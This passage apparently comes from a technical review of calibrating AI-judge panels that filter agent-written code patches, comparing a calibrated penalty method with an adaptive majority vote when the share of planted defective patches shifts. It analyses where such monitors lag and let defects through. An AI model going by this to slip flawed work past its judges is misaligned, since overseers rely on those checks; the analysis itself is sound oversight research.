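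A shift is hard to detect quickly with a 5% target. In the example, the fixed threshold produces 0.15 extra bad releases per output after the rise. In stable conditions, the number of bad releases per 100 outputs has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The panel would reach a limit of 3 extra bad releases after about 20 outputs, but that limit would cause many false alarms. A limit of 6 would rarely cause one, but the panel would reach it only after about 40 outputs and 6 extra bad releases, more than the step rule needs for its entire adjustment.

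The operator may know when a shift happens, for instance after switching generators. One method in *Announced Breaks* discards its old scores when a break is announced, and another restarts with a large step size that shrinks with each update. If a panel with a 5% target discarded its record under the refit rule with a guarantee for the next output, it would have to reject everything until it had 19 new labels.

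If the same conditions are likely to recur, the operator can save the old settings and reuse them. The method in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) keeps a separate setting for each state of the system and switches when a model predicts a change of state. Its theoretical advantage over an ordinary step rule is the ratio of the saved setting's distance from the new ideal setting to the current setting's distance from it. In the example, a second rise to 80% would then cause fewer than 0.1 extra bad releases, compared with 3.75 for a rule that had fully relaxed in the meantime. The proof assumes that the predicted and real changes of state coincide. An unfamiliar state or a late prediction would bring back much of the overshoot.

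## The direct test of an adaptive vote under a changing base rate

The delays in the previous section come from calculations and forecasting experiments, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tests an adaptive majority vote on an actual panel of AI judges. The share of bad outputs rises from 20% to 80% and falls back, and the paper compares the vote with its own method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO). CCO stayed within two percentage points of its target throughout, but the vote went far above its target. However, the two methods differ in more than one way, and the researchers' explanation fits only part of the results.

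### How the two methods choose a patch

The test uses the coding experiment described earlier, with three patches for each of 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests. The agent spent 9 to 12 turns (rounds of work with its tools) on the most thorough patch, 5 to 8 on the middle one and 1 to 4 on the quickest. The researchers scored a patch's usefulness as its number of turns divided by 12. Only thorough patches carried a planted defect, so the base rate here is the share of issues whose thorough patch is bad. If the system releases one patch for every issue, the violation rate and contamination are the same.

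Ten judges scored each patch from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided the scores by 10. Each judge was a separate call to the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and saw the issue, the patch and four randomly chosen files from the project. The judges probably share many errors because they are the same model, although seeing different files may reduce the overlap.

The adaptive vote refits the judges' score cut-off to all past data, drops any patch that a majority of judges score below the cut-off, and releases the most useful remaining patch.

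CCO doesn't count votes. It gives each patch a penalty based on how differently the judges score it from the quickest patch:

penalty = Σ |score for this patch − score for the quickest patch|, summed over the ten judges

It then releases the patch with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × penalty

The quickest patch has no penalty, so CCO chooses it over any patch that the judges score differently when λ is large enough. CCO adjusts λ with the step rule of Lekeufack and colleagues but keeps it at or above zero. The main experiment uses a step size of 0.3, so with a 5% target, a bad release raises λ by 0.285 and any other release lowers it by 0.015.

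The two methods can give different results from the same scores. Suppose the thorough patch took 12 turns and the quickest took 3, so their usefulness values are 1 and 0.25. Six judges give both patches 0.9, while the other four give the thorough patch 0.2 and the quickest 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, the vote accepts the thorough patch by six to four. CCO gives it a penalty of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 and ranks the quickest patch higher once λ is above 0.75/2.8, or about 0.27. A single bad release can raise λ from zero to that level. CCO also penalises a patch that the judges score higher than the quickest one, because the formula uses the absolute difference between the scores.

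### Results in stable and changing conditions

When the share of thorough patches that were defective stayed at half, both methods had similar violation rates close to the target, but CCO settled 2 to 7 times sooner. The researchers attribute this to the fact that CCO updates λ directly, whereas the vote has to refit a cut-off.

The shift test set the share of defective thorough patches at 20% for the first 100 issues, 80% for the next 100 and 20% for the last 100. The table gives the share of issues for which each method released a defective patch.

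| Target | Method | First 100 issues (20% bad) | Middle 100 (80% bad) | Final 100 (20% bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | CCO | 6.7% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| 5% | Adaptive vote | 8.8% | 18.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | CCO | 12.0% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| 10% | Adaptive vote | 12.5% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| 15% | CCO | 14.4% | 15.1% | 14.4% |
| 15% | Adaptive vote | 14.9% | 22.0% | 20.2% |

The largest difference is in the middle period at the 5% target, where the vote released three times as many defective patches as CCO. With 80% of the thorough patches defective, the vote still stopped about 77% of the defects, compared with about 92% for CCO. The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4 family models and report that CCO again matched its target more closely, but they give no figures.

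### Slow averaging explains only part of the pattern

According to the researchers, the vote exceeds its target because its cut-off responds to a running rate over the whole record, so it adapts too slowly. They give the same reason for the vote's rate staying high after the shift reverses. This happened at the 10% and 15% targets, but at the 5% target the vote's final rate was slightly below target.

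The refit calculation in the previous section provides a check because it describes a rule whose only problem is slow averaging. That rule's violation rates are proportional to the target, at about 2.2 times the target in the high period and less than half of it afterwards.

| Target | High period, calculated | High period, reported | Final period, calculated | Final period, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
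| 5% | 11% | 18.2% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 22% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| 15% | 33% | 22.0% | 6.8% | 20.2% |

In the high period, the vote did worse than calculated at the 5% target and better at the 10% and 15% targets. The excess over the target also didn't grow with the target, although slow averaging should make it do so. It was 13.2 points at the 5% target, 5.5 at 10% and 7.0 at 15%.

In the final period, the vote was too lenient at the 10% and 15% targets. This is even harder to explain, because a rule still influenced by the high period should be too strict once defects become rare again. At the 15% target, the vote released a defective patch for 20.2% of issues when only about 20% of the thorough patches were defective, so it stopped almost none of them. A cut-off fitted to the whole record would have let through 30% to 38% of the defects.

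The calculation assumes that the rule replays old outputs at each possible cut-off. If the rule counts actual releases instead, the vote should have been even stricter. The three targets allow 15, 30 and 45 defective patches over all 300 issues, and by the end of the high period the vote had already released about 27, 28 and 37. That left room for none, two and eight in the final period, but the vote released 4.6, 14.2 and 20.2.

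Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the reported and calculated rates in the final period. Even if each figure came from a single run of 100 issues, the reported rates at the 10% and 15% targets would be more than four standard errors above the calculated ones.

Because the scores are coarse, the only cut-offs available to the vote may have been either too strict or too lenient. This could explain why the rates in the high period don't rise steadily with the target. It doesn't explain the final period at the 15% target, because a cut-off that let nearly every defect through would have had a rate of 40% to 50% when replayed on the record.

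Another possibility is that the judges became worse at spotting defects in the last 100 issues. The issues come from several software projects, and the system processed them in sequence. If the later projects were harder to review, an old cut-off would let more defects through, and a refit on all past data would be slow to correct this. CCO would respond to the extra bad releases whatever their cause. The paper doesn't describe the order of the issues, so this is a guess.

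Slow averaging probably contributed to the 18.2%, since a refit on all past data must lag after a sudden rise. But it can't explain all the results in the table, and the high rates in the final period suggest another cause in the vote or the data.

### The comparison changes two things at once

CCO differs from the vote both in how it combines scores and in how it updates. Either difference could explain its better results.

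CCO uses more of the information in the scores because it takes account of how strongly a minority of judges object, while the vote only counts which side of the cut-off each score falls on. CCO also allows finer adjustments because its penalties can take many values. A small change in λ may change the choice for a few issues, whereas moving the vote's cut-off past one score value can change the verdict on many patches at once.

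The update rule may matter just as much. In the high period at the 5% target, CCO released 6.1 defective patches per 100 issues, 1.1 more than the target allowed. If the shift test used the same step size of 0.3, the identity behind the step rule's guarantee implies that λ rose by only about 0.33 over that period, and a single bad release would raise it by almost that much. CCO may have adapted quickly because its steps were large compared with the change it needed. A vote whose cut-off also moved in large steps might have done as well.

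Large steps can also make a filter too strict. The shift table omits how many issues each method solved, so we can't tell from it whether this happened. In the stable experiment, CCO with a 5% target solved only slightly more issues than a system that always chose the quickest patch. The vote may have solved more issues than CCO during the shift, which would be some compensation for its higher violation rate.

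The table's precision is also uncertain because the researchers report neither the number of runs nor error bars. If the results came from a single run of 100 issues per period and the two methods' results were independent, the 12.1-point gap between the vote and CCO at the 5% target in the high period would be about 2.7 standard errors. No other gap in the table would exceed 1.3 standard errors.

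The figures probably average several runs, however, because one run of 100 issues can produce only whole percentages. At least ten equal runs would be needed to produce every figure in the table. With ten independent runs, the gaps at the 10% and 15% targets in the last two periods would be between 2.7 and 4 standard errors. Runs that reuse the same issues and judges' scores are not independent, so the true precision is lower and can't be worked out from the table.

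The shift was artificial, since the researchers chose its timing and size. The rules also received immediate, error-free feedback on whether each release was bad, which an operator might wait weeks for or never get. The researchers acknowledge that planting defects allows controlled measurement but does not replace measuring problems that arise naturally.

### Fixed and adaptive penalties in a simulated landscape

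The patch experiment did not include a fixed vote, but its results can be roughly estimated, because a fixed rule's violation rate quadruples when the base rate does. A vote that kept its average strictness from the first period would have released defective patches for about 35%, 50% and 60% of issues in the high period at the three targets. The adaptive vote did so for only 18.2%, 15.5% and 22.0%, so refitting appears to have helped despite its lag. A stricter fixed vote could have released fewer defective patches than this estimate, but it would have rejected more good patches when defects were rare.

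The paper's closest experiment on fixed rules uses a gridworld, a simulated landscape of 10 by 12 cells. An agent crosses it to reach a goal, and any step onto a cell that contains wildlife counts as a violation. Eight species live there, and they are dense in summer and sparse in winter, in a cycle of 50 steps. The agent can also stay where it is, which is the cautious default.

Both methods in this experiment use one scoring function for each species and combine the scores in the same way. A weight λ determines how much the resulting penalty counts against progress towards the goal. The fixed method, Attainable Utility Preservation, keeps λ at 0.2, while CCO adjusts it with the step rule. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of adapting λ, which the patch experiment doesn't do.

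The researchers ran each setting five times for 1,000 steps. They compared settings with nearly equal violation rates, 22.5% for the fixed penalty and 22.9% for CCO. CCO earned a reward of 70, against 62 for the fixed penalty. The fixed penalty could evidently reach about the same long-run violation rate, but it led to worse choices about when to take risks.

To see how the methods behaved, the researchers also ran both on identical maps for 70 steps:

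| Season | Method | Total harm | Longest wait, in steps | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed penalty | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | CCO | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed penalty | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | CCO | 55 | 12 | 36 |

Harm is the number of animals in the cells the agent entered. CCO was more cautious when wildlife was dense and explored more when it was sparse. It caused less harm in summer and more in winter, and its total over the two maps was slightly higher, at 116 against 107. Its advantage was that it visited more cells in the safer season. With only one map for each season, these numbers illustrate the behaviour but don't measure it precisely.

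CCO's violation rate also varied less between runs than the fixed penalty's, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3. Most of this stability comes from the step rule, which ties the long-run rate to the target, so it is weak evidence that CCO made better individual decisions.

The result may not carry over to a panel of AI judges. The gridworld's scores come from exact calculations, and its risk changes gradually and repeatedly, whereas the patch experiment has one sudden rise and one sudden fall. The gridworld result does show that an adaptive rule can earn more than a fixed one at the same violation rate when risk rises and falls.

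### Fixed thresholds on a single score

Two studies of language models compare fixed and adaptive thresholds more directly, although each uses one score per output instead of a vote.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested a system that answers only if a confidence score reaches a cut-off, using tasks such as question answering and information extraction. One test made high-risk examples up to three times as common, which is close to a base-rate shift. The share of configurations that violated the target rose from 8% to 56% with a fixed cut-off but stayed below 12% with an adaptive one.

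The adaptive cut-off did no better than the fixed one when the system moved to a different dataset. Both missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, where the error rate before any filtering was between 40% and 84%. The target was a limit on contamination (the share of released answers that are wrong), which a step rule doesn't control. When 40% of answers are wrong, even a perfect filter has to withhold a third of all answers to bring contamination down to 10%.

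As written, the update that Kotte describes lowers the cut-off after a mistake and so releases more answers. A step rule should do the opposite. This may be only a misprint, but if the code has the same error, the results don't test a step rule.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, separated the parts of an adaptive rule more carefully. They simulated five streams of prompts, each with three shifts, and ran every method on 30 random versions of each stream. A violation was a risk score above the method's threshold, and the target violation rate was 10%. Averaged over the streams, the violation rate was 66.6% with a fixed threshold and 14.6% with a threshold refitted to a recent window. Every method with a step update was within two percentage points of the target.

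Their full method refits the threshold to past scores, giving more weight to prompts similar to the current one, and uses a step update to adjust the level at which it refits. During the first 150 steps after a shift, its violation rate was 9.0%, compared with 21.4% without the step update. The weighting hardly mattered, since using an unweighted window of recent scores with the same step update gave a rate of 8.8%.

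The advantage was smaller on real model outputs. When GPT-2 continued prompts of varying toxicity, violation rates after a shift were 14.4% with a fixed threshold, 11.4% with a refitted one and 9.5% with the full method. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the fixed threshold did as well as the full method, at 9.7% against 9.8%, because the threshold needed for the 10% target barely moved even though the questions varied in difficulty between subjects.

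These results make it plausible that the step update produced much of CCO's advantage over the vote, but they don't prove it, because they involve a single score rather than a combination of ten judges.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would test both ways of combining scores, the majority vote and CCO's penalty, each with a fixed setting, a refit on all past data and a step rule, for six versions in total. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* reports results under shift for two of these, the refitted vote and the step-updated penalty.

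The step-updated vote is the most informative missing version. Comparing it with the refitted vote would show the effect of the update rule, since both count votes the same way, and comparing it with CCO would show the effect of how the scores are combined. If the step-updated vote also stayed near 6% in the high period at a 5% target, the refit would be the main cause of the refitted vote's 18.2%. If it rose nearly that high, the cause would be the vote itself. A refitted penalty would be a second check, because the two changes may have more effect together than separately.

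Most of this experiment would need no new calls to the models. The researchers saved the judges' scores, each patch's usefulness and its test results so that they could replay CCO's choices at different targets, and they could use the same records to test the other versions. They would need a clean and a defective version of each thorough patch to change the base rate without changing the issues. They should also shuffle the issues in every run, which would show whether the high rates in the final period came from harder issues.

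The researchers need to choose the setting for the fixed versions in advance, on separate labelled issues at the 20% base rate, since a setting chosen after seeing the shift would have an unfair advantage. They should choose the step sizes the same way. Otherwise, a difference between two versions could be due only to larger steps in one of them.

Every version should run on the same shuffled streams, including some without a shift, and the results should include the number of issues solved as well as the violation rate. About 20 independent runs would reduce the standard error of a gap like the one at the 5% target from 4.5 points to 1. Runs that shuffle the same 300 issues aren't fully independent, so the error bars should also reflect the limited number of issues.
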